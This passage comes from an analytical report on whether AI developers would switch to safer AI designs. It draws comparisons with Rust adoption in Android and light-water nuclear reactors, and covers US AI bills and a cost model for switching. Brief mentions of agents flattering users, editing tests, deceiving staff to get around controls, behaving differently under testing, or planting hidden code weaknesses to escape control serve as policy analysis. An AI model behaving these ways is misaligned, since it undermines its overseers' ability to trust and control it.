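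However, the robot is only as safe as its predictions. If the world model fails to detect the hand, the faster plan still has a cost of 1 and the robot chooses it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety. Mistakes in what the system observes, remembers, predicts or values can lead to unsafe decisions, and can persist when the system updates itself. Planning can also find plans that the model wrongly rates as good, just as it can find actions that a guardrail wrongly approves. The design also chooses actions for their effects, which Bengio wants to keep Scientist AI's predictor from doing.

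*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) offers a possible reply. It argues that a system could build a simplified, logical version of its world model as it learns, measure how much the two differ, and use the simplified version to check its plans. That would combine LeCun's approach with guaranteed safe AI. Parts of such a system exist in separate research projects, but the complete system is still a proposal.

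AMI has raised much more from investors than governments have committed to the designs proposed purely for safety. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old, from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. That is several times what Canada and Germany have committed to LawZero. AMI's investors could profit if its machines are more capable, whether or not they are also safer.

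### Costs and adoption in late 2026

| Design | Layer changed | Measured cost | Evidence | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | Architecture | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Readable circuits in small models | Research; OpenAI released models and code |
| Steerling-8B | Architecture and training objective | No known like-for-like figure | An 8-billion-weight model and the company's own tests | Released by Guide Labs; no known usage figure |
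| Guaranteed safe AI | System around the model | No known figure for a general agent; 27 person-years for seL4 | Proofs about specific software | Eight ARIA cybersecurity projects |
| MONA | Training objective | No known figure for a leading agent | Three small test environments | Research; no known product |
| LeCun's world models | Architecture, training objective and system around the model | No known figure for matching RL-trained agents | Short robot tasks | In development at AMI Labs; no known usage figure |

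## Two technologies where safety was a reason to switch

RLHF made products better as well as safer, so its spread is weak evidence that AI developers would switch paradigms for safety alone. Other industries have longer records of choosing between safer and less safe designs. Google cut the share of Android's security flaws caused by memory errors from 76 percent to under 20 percent in six years, mainly by writing new code in safer programming languages. In nuclear power, most electricity companies bought light-water reactors, even though some engineers considered other designs safer.

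### A memory error, and how Rust prevents it

In C and C++, the languages behind much of the world's system software, programmers manage memory themselves. These four lines of C give a block of memory back and then use it again:

```c
char *name = malloc(4);   // ask for four bytes
strcpy(name, "Ann");      // store "Ann" in them
free(name);               // give the bytes back
printf("%s", name);       // read them anyway
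```

A C compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, will accept this, perhaps with a warning. By the last line, the four bytes may hold part of something else, such as a password. Such errors can let an attacker read secrets, or take over the program by choosing what goes into the reused memory.

The same mistake in Rust does not compile:

```rust
let name = String::from("Ann");
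drop(name);               // give the text up
println!("{name}");       // error: name no longer owns it
```

In Rust, every value has exactly one owner. Here, `drop` takes ownership of the text and frees its memory, so the compiler rejects the third line. Other parts of a program can borrow a value, but the compiler rejects any borrowing that might outlast the owner. These checks happen before the program runs, so they don't slow it down. Rust handles another common error, writing past the end of a list, mostly with a check at run time that stops the program.

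Some jobs, such as controlling hardware, need operations that the compiler cannot check. Programmers put these in blocks marked `unsafe` and take responsibility for them.

### Why changing only new code was enough

Google's Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages around 2019, when memory errors caused 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities. That share had fallen to 24 percent by 2024 (Google, 2024) and was below 20 percent in 2025 (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025). The industry norm is about 70 percent.

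The team left most of the old code alone, and most of Android's code was still memory-unsafe in 2024. Memory-safety vulnerabilities still fell as a share of all vulnerabilities because vulnerabilities are concentrated in new or recently changed code. As people find and fix them, the number left in a piece of code falls roughly in proportion to *e*^(−*t*/λ), where *t* is the code's age and λ is the average time a vulnerability survives. With λ at 2.5 years, five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, so a team that stopped adding unsafe code when 100 vulnerabilities remained would have about 14 left five years later. A large study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which lower the factor to 3.4.

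The yearly number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, and Google expected 36 for 2024, so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common. Android still has many flaws, and Arghire (2026) reports in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* that those updates alone fixed more than 200. The decay formula describes how fast people found flaws in the past, and AI tools that search old code could change that rate.

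Vander Stoep also reports that Android had about 5 million lines of Rust with one known memory vulnerability, which Google fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. One flaw is a tiny sample, and people have had less time to search the Rust code. But even with ten flaws, Rust's density would be about 500 times lower.

About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in `unsafe` blocks, and Rust's memory-safety guarantee depends on programmers writing that code correctly. In November 2026, *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reported that a Microsoft team had found memory bugs in Rust's core libraries, some of which safe code could trigger. The guarantee also doesn't cover other kinds of security flaws. In August 2026, Openwall (2026) published the results of an AI-assisted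 search of Rust packages that had confirmed 63 flaws, including ways to make programs crash.

### Who paid for the change

Rust and C code can call each other, so a team can rewrite a single component in Rust, or use Rust just for new components. Google spent money on making this easier, including a $1 million grant to the Rust Foundation and tools for connecting Rust with C++. David's account of the typewriter explains why this compatibility was important. If every component had needed to use the same language, nobody could have switched without rewriting everything.

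Programmers had to learn Rust, whose rules can frustrate people used to C, and for years few knew it well. But once Android's engineers had learned it, they worked faster. Vander Stoep reports that code changes in Rust spent about 25 percent less time in review than those in C++, and that engineers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Engineers did not choose languages at random, so Rust may not explain the whole difference. Still, what AI researchers call the alignment tax seems to have been negative after engineers had learned Rust.

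Governments mostly gave advice. The White House called for wide adoption of memory-safe languages in 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency published joint guidance. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls these languages the most comprehensive protection against memory flaws. The agencies accept that switching is not always possible, for instance in old systems, according to ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* CISA also asked software makers to publish memory-safety plans by January 2026. This is not a legal requirement, but federal buyers could make it a condition of sale, according to Curtail, a software vendor. Android had started five years before the White House's call, so government pressure can't explain its switch.

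Google had its own reasons to act because it has to fix Android's flaws and gains when its engineers work faster. Many open-source libraries have no owner with these incentives. *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the American think tank IFP, argues that markets will not secure libraries that thousands of companies use but only a few volunteers maintain. It recommends spending $100 million, partly from the government, to translate 100 million lines of code into Rust with AI before 2030.

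### Translating old code with AI

That proposal works out at $1 a line, and by 2026 at least one large project had cost less. Bun, a program for running JavaScript, had 535,496 lines in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, as C does. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes moving it to Rust in 11 days with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features, so they would never have done it. At public prices, the work cost $165,000, or about 31 cents a line, according to Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*

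Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. The project was also unusually well suited to translation, because its test suite had a million checks that did not depend on the language and an engineer who knew the code thoroughly was working on it. The translation followed the old code closely. Vanek, in *Bun's million-line Rust rewrite is now mainline*, cites a count of about 13,000 `unsafe` blocks when Sumner merged it, so much of the code that Rust's guarantee could cover was not yet covered. Claude's new code once freed some memory while a C library was still using it. The code compiled, but a second copy of Claude caught the error in review.

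Other results also suggest that translation needs careful checking. Google used AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust and kept its speed, but people still had to oversee the work, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026). *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models translated 2,653 C programs into Rust. Letting the best model, GPT-4o, repair its own mistakes raised its success rate from 54 to 80 percent, but some kinds of vulnerability survived in the Rust versions. GPT-4o is far weaker than the models of late 2026.

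AI is also changing which language people choose for new code. In *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, Matsakis (2026) argues that Rust's strict compiler helps keep AI agents on track, and quotes a report that by October 2026 Meta's engineers had written twice as much Rust that year as in the previous nine years combined. Matsakis helps design Rust, which probably makes him more enthusiastic about it. However, the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted in Willison (2026), concluded from Bun that languages no longer lock projects in much, and that a project could drop Rust just as easily.

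### How light water came to dominate

A nuclear reactor needs a coolant to carry away heat. Most designs also need a moderator, which slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Heavy-water reactors use water containing a heavier form of hydrogen, which absorbs fewer neutrons, so the reactors can run on natural uranium. Gas-cooled reactors typically use carbon dioxide or helium as the coolant and graphite as the moderator.

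The economist Robin Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that light-water reactors won mainly because they had a head start. The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and invested heavily in light water, and the submarine *Nautilus* first sailed on nuclear power in 1955. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, it turned to the same naval group, which oversaw the light-water plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. Engineers learned from each new plant how to build the next one, and buyers came to see the design as less risky. By the time other designs were ready for the market, light water was already established, much as in Arthur's model of lock-in.

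General Electric and Westinghouse then widened the light-water reactor's lead by selling about a dozen plants at fixed prices from 1963, losing hundreds of millions of dollars on them. They were subsidizing the technology that was already ahead, whereas Liebowitz and Margolis expect a sponsor to rescue a better technology by subsidizing its early adopters. Buyers had little evidence to judge the plants by, since companies had ordered 70 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by the time the first full-scale commercial light-water plants were running, according to the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017).

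Europe took longer to settle on light-water reactors. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors looked likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and Britain and France both built them. France switched to light water in 1969, and Britain began building its first large light-water plant in the late 1980s.

### Why safety claims did not decide the matter

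After a reactor shuts down, its fuel still gives off heat, at first about 6 percent of full power. In a plant that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 180 megawatts. If a light-water reactor loses its water, fission stops because the water is also the moderator. The remaining heat can still melt the fuel.

Supporters of gas-cooled designs pointed out that a large mass of graphite heats up slowly, which gives operators more time, and that gas cannot boil away. In the Canadian heavy-water design, the fuel tubes run through a separate tank of cool heavy water that can absorb heat in an emergency. But hot graphite can react with air, and a British air-cooled graphite reactor at Windscale caught fire in 1957. The Canadian design also has a hazard, because the moderator stays in place when coolant boils away, so the power rises until the shutdown systems act. Engineers could rank the designs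 differently depending on which accident worried them most.

Developers could also make light-water reactors acceptable without replacing them. Early US safety standards kept reactors far from cities, but a distant plant could not compete on price. According to Physics Today, engineers therefore studied strong containment buildings as an alternative to distance, and designed them around the "maximum credible accident", the worst one they thought possible. In late 2026, AI developers are doing something similar when they add monitors to an agent but keep its training method.

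Operating experience could not quickly show which reactor design was safer. Suppose one design has a severe accident once in 10,000 years of operation and another once in 100,000. If companies run 100 reactors of each design for ten years, the worse design has about a 90 percent chance of having no severe accident, and the better one about 99 percent. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island came in 1979, after American companies had placed nearly all their reactor orders. US law had also limited operators' liability for accidents since 1957, so a company that bought a safer reactor would have received only part of the benefit.

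### Objections to Cowan's account

Some writers go further than Cowan. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water reactors kept engineers from developing a safer reactor, even after severe accidents. The blog Understanding Society (2018) argues that light water reactors blocked designs that were both safer and cheaper, although a former nuclear worker replied on the blog that this greatly understates the difficulty.

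The Department of Energy study offers a more direct counterargument, reporting that light-water designs outperformed the others in the US government's experimental and demonstration programmes. *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, on the pro-nuclear site Atomic Insights, adds that decades of operation have justified much of the early optimism about light water. Historians have also questioned whether the alternatives were chosen on technical merit. The study *Political Designs* treats two French reactors as products of national politics. France's early gas-cooled reactors could make plutonium for weapons as well as electricity.

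Cowan explains persuasively why light water reached the market first, but it is much less certain that a better design lost. France and Britain knew gas-cooled reactors well and still moved to light water, although by then light water had received far more investment. No alternative received comparable development, so we can't know how safe or cheap one would have become. Liebowitz and Margolis consider lock-in harmful only if people knew about a better option and could have afforded it, and the evidence does not establish that such an option existed.

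The alternatives have survived on a small scale. Heavy-water reactors make up roughly a tenth of the world's fleet, mostly in Canada and India. Britain is gradually closing its gas-cooled reactors. China began commercial operation of a new helium-cooled plant in December 2023, after tests in which its two small reactors cooled down safely without active cooling. The tests are good evidence for the safety claim, but the plant produces 210 megawatts, about a fifth of the output of a large light-water reactor. Light water has problems too, as companies have completed only two reactors of the American AP1000 design outside China, both at Vogtle in Georgia, according to Breakthrough Journal.

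### How far either case applies to AI

Android's engineers could switch one component at a time and count the results within a few years. A power company had to choose a whole plant that would run for decades and rely on arguments about accidents that might never happen. The US government encouraged the use of Rust after companies had begun to adopt it, whereas the Navy paid for light-water reactors before there was a civilian market.

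AI developers replace their models within months, so they are less tied to old equipment than power companies are, and closer to Android's position. But Android got safer because people kept fixing the old code while adding safe code alongside it. A new model trained by the old method can bring new faults, and a developer can't replace half of its weights with safer ones. The nearest equivalent is to give some tasks to a safer system or use one as a guardrail, but an unsafe agent could still do serious damage elsewhere.

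Rust also has a compiler that applies precise rules to every line outside the `unsafe` blocks. Nobody has a comparable check for whether an agent is honest. The failures developers have been able to reduce are ones they can count, such as flattery or edited tests. For a failure as serious as an AI escaping human control, they are in much the same position as the reactor engineers. They also have to consider that an AI agent, unlike a reactor, might behave differently because someone is testing it.

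## What could make developers switch, and what holds them back

By December 2026, developers of RL-trained agents had some reasons to look for a replacement. OpenAI had cancelled a finished model, and Congress was considering three bills that could let the government block dangerous models. But none of the bills would require a different design, and customers want agents that finish long tasks without help. Without a legal requirement, a developer will compare the cost of switching with the losses a safer design would prevent, and much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on other people.

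### Whether agents beat tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen expects agent AIs, which act on their own, to outcompete tool AIs, even if tools are safer. A tool AI supplies information and leaves the action to a person, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route.

The first reason is speed. Suppose a task takes an hour, half of it for the AI's work and half for a person to check the result. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the task still takes just over 30 minutes, whereas an agent that nobody checks finishes in 18 seconds. People can also make the result worse. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, the humans at first helped a lot by choosing among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of the humans' mistakes.

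Gwern's second reason is that agents should be more intelligent than tools. A system that chooses which experiment to run next, or which examples to study, can learn more from the same amount of data. An agent can also choose not to act, so the best possible agent should be at least as good as the best possible tool.

Developers' behaviour since then fits the first argument well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that companies build agents because their users want them. The second argument is weaker, because training may never find the best possible agent. Language models also learn most of their facts by predicting fixed text, though R1-Zero's progress in mathematics showed that practice helps too.

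Neither argument shows that developers must train agents by RL, because a program that acts on a predictor's advice is also an agent. Gwern's case is therefore strong against a design that only gives advice, but much weaker against the agents Bengio eventually hopes to build. Gwern also accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain.

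Eric Drexler, known for early work on nanotechnology, has proposed that many AI services, each with a limited task, budget and deadline, could together do broad work. For an app, one service might write a specification, another several versions of the code, and a third the tests. The services can call one another without waiting for a person, which removes most of the delay in Gwern's example. None needs a goal that lasts beyond its task.

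A system of services works best when someone can divide the task in advance. If a repair takes an unexpected turn after 20 commands, an agent can continue, but a system of services needs something to reorganise the work, and whatever does that starts to resemble an agent. The forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as saying that the importance of the danger from agents is "assumed, not debated". The post adds that anyone who can build safe general AI could probably use the same methods to build unsafe agents, whether or not the safe version consists of tools. So even if services are good enough for most work, someone would still have to stop people from building unsafe agents.

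### Whether researchers can choose their paradigm

The AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued that people who need to solve a problem don't get to choose the paradigm that will solve it. In the 1980s many computer vision researchers treated vision as applied mathematics, partly because mathematical solutions have attractive properties. Talented people spent years on geometry and optimisation, but learned methods later did better. Hendrycks and Woodside also correctly expected RL to go through an upheaval, because in 2022 large models had not yet transformed it as they had language and vision.

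Their argument is a reason for caution about designs that come with a safety proof. Such a proof is attractive for much the same reasons as the old mathematics of vision, but it doesn't make a system good at its job. Still, researchers sometimes have more than one paradigm that works, as they did with convolutional networks and vision transformers. What counts as working can also change. If a company won't release models that deceive its staff, a training method that keeps producing them has failed by the company's standard, however well those models score on programming tests.

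Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, assumes that leading AI will keep coming from the current paradigm, and focuses on safety measures that developers can easily add to their existing training process. The plan also allows that powerful AI could arrive soon, which would leave developers little time for anything more ambitious.

That approach is sensible for a company that has to protect the systems it is building, but it can also help bring about what it assumes. If most safety researchers work on monitors and training data for RL-trained agents, those agents get somewhat safer each year while the alternatives stay untested. If the added measures work well enough, though, nobody needs a replacement.

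### Competition between companies and countries

Competition leaves AI companies little attention for other designs, as Bengio has complained. His open letter to their staff, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), describes two arguments for staying in the race. One is that the United States can't let China be first to build AI that improves itself. The other is that each American company believes only it would use such a system morally. Bengio rejects both because he thinks no company and neither country is ready to build one safely.

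This is a good reason for everyone to slow down together. It is less persuasive to a single company, which could lose customers by switching alone without making its rivals any safer. Bengio recalls that the United States offered in 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control, and that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council alongside Bengio in autumn 2026, and Bengio reports that their speeches were very similar to his. The two leaders might accept a rule that bound all their competitors, but Bengio does not expect governments to regulate in time.

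### What US law asks for

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A federal executive order of June 2026 relies on developers to volunteer their models for testing before release (Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside*). In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) criticized the order for setting up a workable framework without making it mandatory.

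In practice the government has been more forceful. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and says the administration has not published the framework or specified which models it covers. A developer can therefore lose sales because of a government decision without being able to look up what kind of design would have prevented it. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

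Congress has three proposals before it, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare:

| Proposal | Who tests models | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards; liability when models take unintended actions against third parties; limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
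| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

None of them requires or explicitly favours a particular way of building AI. Neither does a September letter to the Senate in which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups ask for binding standards and independent audits. Leaving the choice of design open is probably wise, since nobody has shown that a safer design can replace an agent, and a law that named one could lock in a mistake.

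The details of a law could still favour one design over the other. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would have exempted an ordinary model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations but covered a safer replacement that took twice as many. It also judged precautions by whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a very useful agent could pass with more risk than a less useful predictor. But developers would have had to report a model that deceived them to get around their controls, if this showed that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, which would count against a training method that produces deception.

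The SAFE AI Act would probably do more to help a safer design. Its liability rule would make developers pay for some of the harm their models do to others. It would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing body, require developers to limit the growth of their models' capabilities and keep meaningful human oversight, which could slow the incumbent design while others catch up. The sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and would let states pass stronger laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). But most of the act would take effect only 18 months after it became law, which would be July 2028 if it became law on 1 January 2027.

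An earlier Senate draft would have given AI companies a duty of care (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A general duty like this could become more demanding once a safer design exists. In many US states, people who sue over a product's design must show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative. Courts have not settled how far such law applies to AI models, but a working alternative would give plaintiffs an argument they don't have now.

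### Public money and company money

Governments can also pay for the alternatives directly. Canada and Germany, for example, have committed support worth more than US$200 million to LawZero. CAISI, which would test models of any design, has an appropriation of only $15 million a year, though an earlier draft bill would have authorised $100 million (Office of Rep. Trahan (2026)).

The July FRONTIER Act gives a rough idea of the spending gap. It reserved its strictest duties for companies that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, or about $9 million a day. At that rate, LawZero's new government money would last about three weeks, and CAISI's annual budget less than two days. The largest developers spend far more.

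LawZero should still easily be able to afford its planned comparison of small models, and developers would learn more from it than from another theoretical argument. Public funding falls short at the next stage, because testing whether the result holds for a leading model costs billions.

### AI that helps with the switch

Switching to a new design takes engineers' time, and AI is reducing the amount needed. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing, which Infobae reported, that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The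 estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Even so, a company like Anthropic could probably write the missing software for an unusual design much faster than Google's researchers could for capsule networks in 2019, with Bun's translation into Rust as a small example.

The same AI help also speeds up work on RL-trained agents. Suppose rebuilding a training system takes 12 months, during which rivals make a year's progress with RL-trained agents. If AI makes both kinds of work four times faster, the rebuilding takes three months, but rivals make what used to be a year's progress in that time. The developer that switches saves on salaries but falls just as far behind. It falls less far behind only if AI speeds up the rebuilding more than it speeds up the rivals' progress. That is plausible, because rebuilding is mostly programming,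 while progress on RL-trained agents also depends on long training runs that faster programming does not shorten. If rebuilding became ten times faster and progress only three times faster, the developer would fall behind by 3.6 months of progress at the old pace, instead of 12.

Chips would still limit how quickly a developer could train the new design at full scale. The AI that writes the replacement would be an RL-trained agent, and Bengio worries that such agents could plant hidden weaknesses in the code of later systems to help those systems escape control. A developer that switched because it distrusted its agents would have to check their work on the new system especially carefully, which would use up some of the time they saved.

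### How much time there is

The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario "AI 2027", published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the authors of the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Earlier changes of paradigm took about this long:

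| Change | Convincing public result | General use | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks in vision | AlexNet, 2012 | 2014 | About 2 years |
| Transformers in translation | 2017 | 2018 | About 1 year |
| Diffusion models | 2021 | About 2023 | About 2 years |
| RLHF for general requests | InstructGPT, 2022 | 2023 | About 1 year |
| RL on checkable tasks | o1, September 2024 | Mid-2025 | Under 1 year |

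These times are counted from the first result that other developers could compare with their own, though the ideas were often much older. Scientist AI does not have such a result yet. If it had one in mid-2027 and then spread as fast as RL on checkable tasks did, developers would be using it widely by about the spring of 2028, or by mid-2029 if it spread at the pace of diffusion models. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, both dates are probably too late to affect how companies build the first AI that can replace their researchers.

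The forecast could easily be wrong. Its main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company, and its authors have just changed their predicted dates substantially. Before the update, the author who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Faster research could also shorten the next transition. But if the forecast is even roughly right, only designs that developers can add to an existing agent, such as a guardrail, are likely to be ready in time without a slowdown.

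### A rule for deciding

A developer that cares only about its own finances should switch if

(*p* − *q*) · *L* > *C* + *B* + *R*.

Here *p* is the chance that a model built the usual way causes a serious failure, *q* is the same chance for a model built with the safer design, and *L* is what such a failure would cost the developer. The costs of switching are *C* for extra compute, *B* for rebuilding software and skills, and *R* for revenue lost to delay.

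Take a $1 billion training run whose replacement needs twice the compute, so *C* is $1 billion. The other numbers are invented too. Rebuilding costs $0.2 billion, and the switch delays the model by three months at $0.2 billion a month, which makes *R* $0.6 billion. The safer design lowers the chance of a serious failure from 20 to 5 percent, and a failure costs the developer $6 billion in cancelled sales and legal claims. The expected loss avoided is 0.15 × 6 = $0.9 billion, half the $1.8 billion that switching costs, so the developer keeps its present method. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

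| Assumption changed | Loss avoided | Cost of switching | Switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.9 billion | $1.8 billion | No |
| Rebuilding is free | $0.9 billion | $1.6 billion | No |
| The switch causes no delay | $0.9 billion | $1.2 billion | No |
| The safer design never fails | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion | No |
| The safer design needs no extra compute | $0.9 billion | $0.8 billion | Yes, narrowly |
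| A failure costs the developer $20 billion | $3.0 billion | $1.8 billion | Yes |

Switching becomes worthwhile for the developer once a failure would cost it more than $12 billion. Having AI write all the new software for free would not make switching worthwhile, and neither would a law that made every rival wait the same three months, even if the delay then cost nothing. Extra compute matters more in the long run because the developer pays for it with every new model, while rebuilding and delay are mostly one-off costs. A weight-sparse transformer, at 100 times the compute, would add $99 billion to the cost of this run and would not be worthwhile at any of the losses considered here.

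Suppose developers could instead keep the agent and add a guardrail that costs $0.45 billion in total and lowers the chance of failure from 20 to 10 percent. If a failure would cost $6 billion, the guardrail and the remaining risk together cost $1.05 billion, compared with $1.2 billion for doing nothing and $2.1 billion for replacing the agent. If a failure would cost $20 billion, the guardrail is still the cheapest choice, at $2.45 billion compared with $2.8 billion for replacement. Replacement becomes the cheapest only when a failure would cost more than $27 billion. A cheap guardrail that works fairly well could therefore make a full replacement less likely, much as containment buildings made light-water reactors acceptable near cities.

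The penalties in the July FRONTIER Act would not change the answer in this example. A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million over a year. If the government suspended the model for 90 days, the developer would lose about $0.6 billion in sales. Liability for harm to third parties could be much larger, but a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the usual method also carries a one-in-500 chance of a disaster that costs the world $1 trillion. Removing that risk would be worth $2 billion to the world, more than the cost of switching. But a developer with $100 billion in assets could lose no more than that, so removing the risk would be worth only $0.2 billion to the developer.
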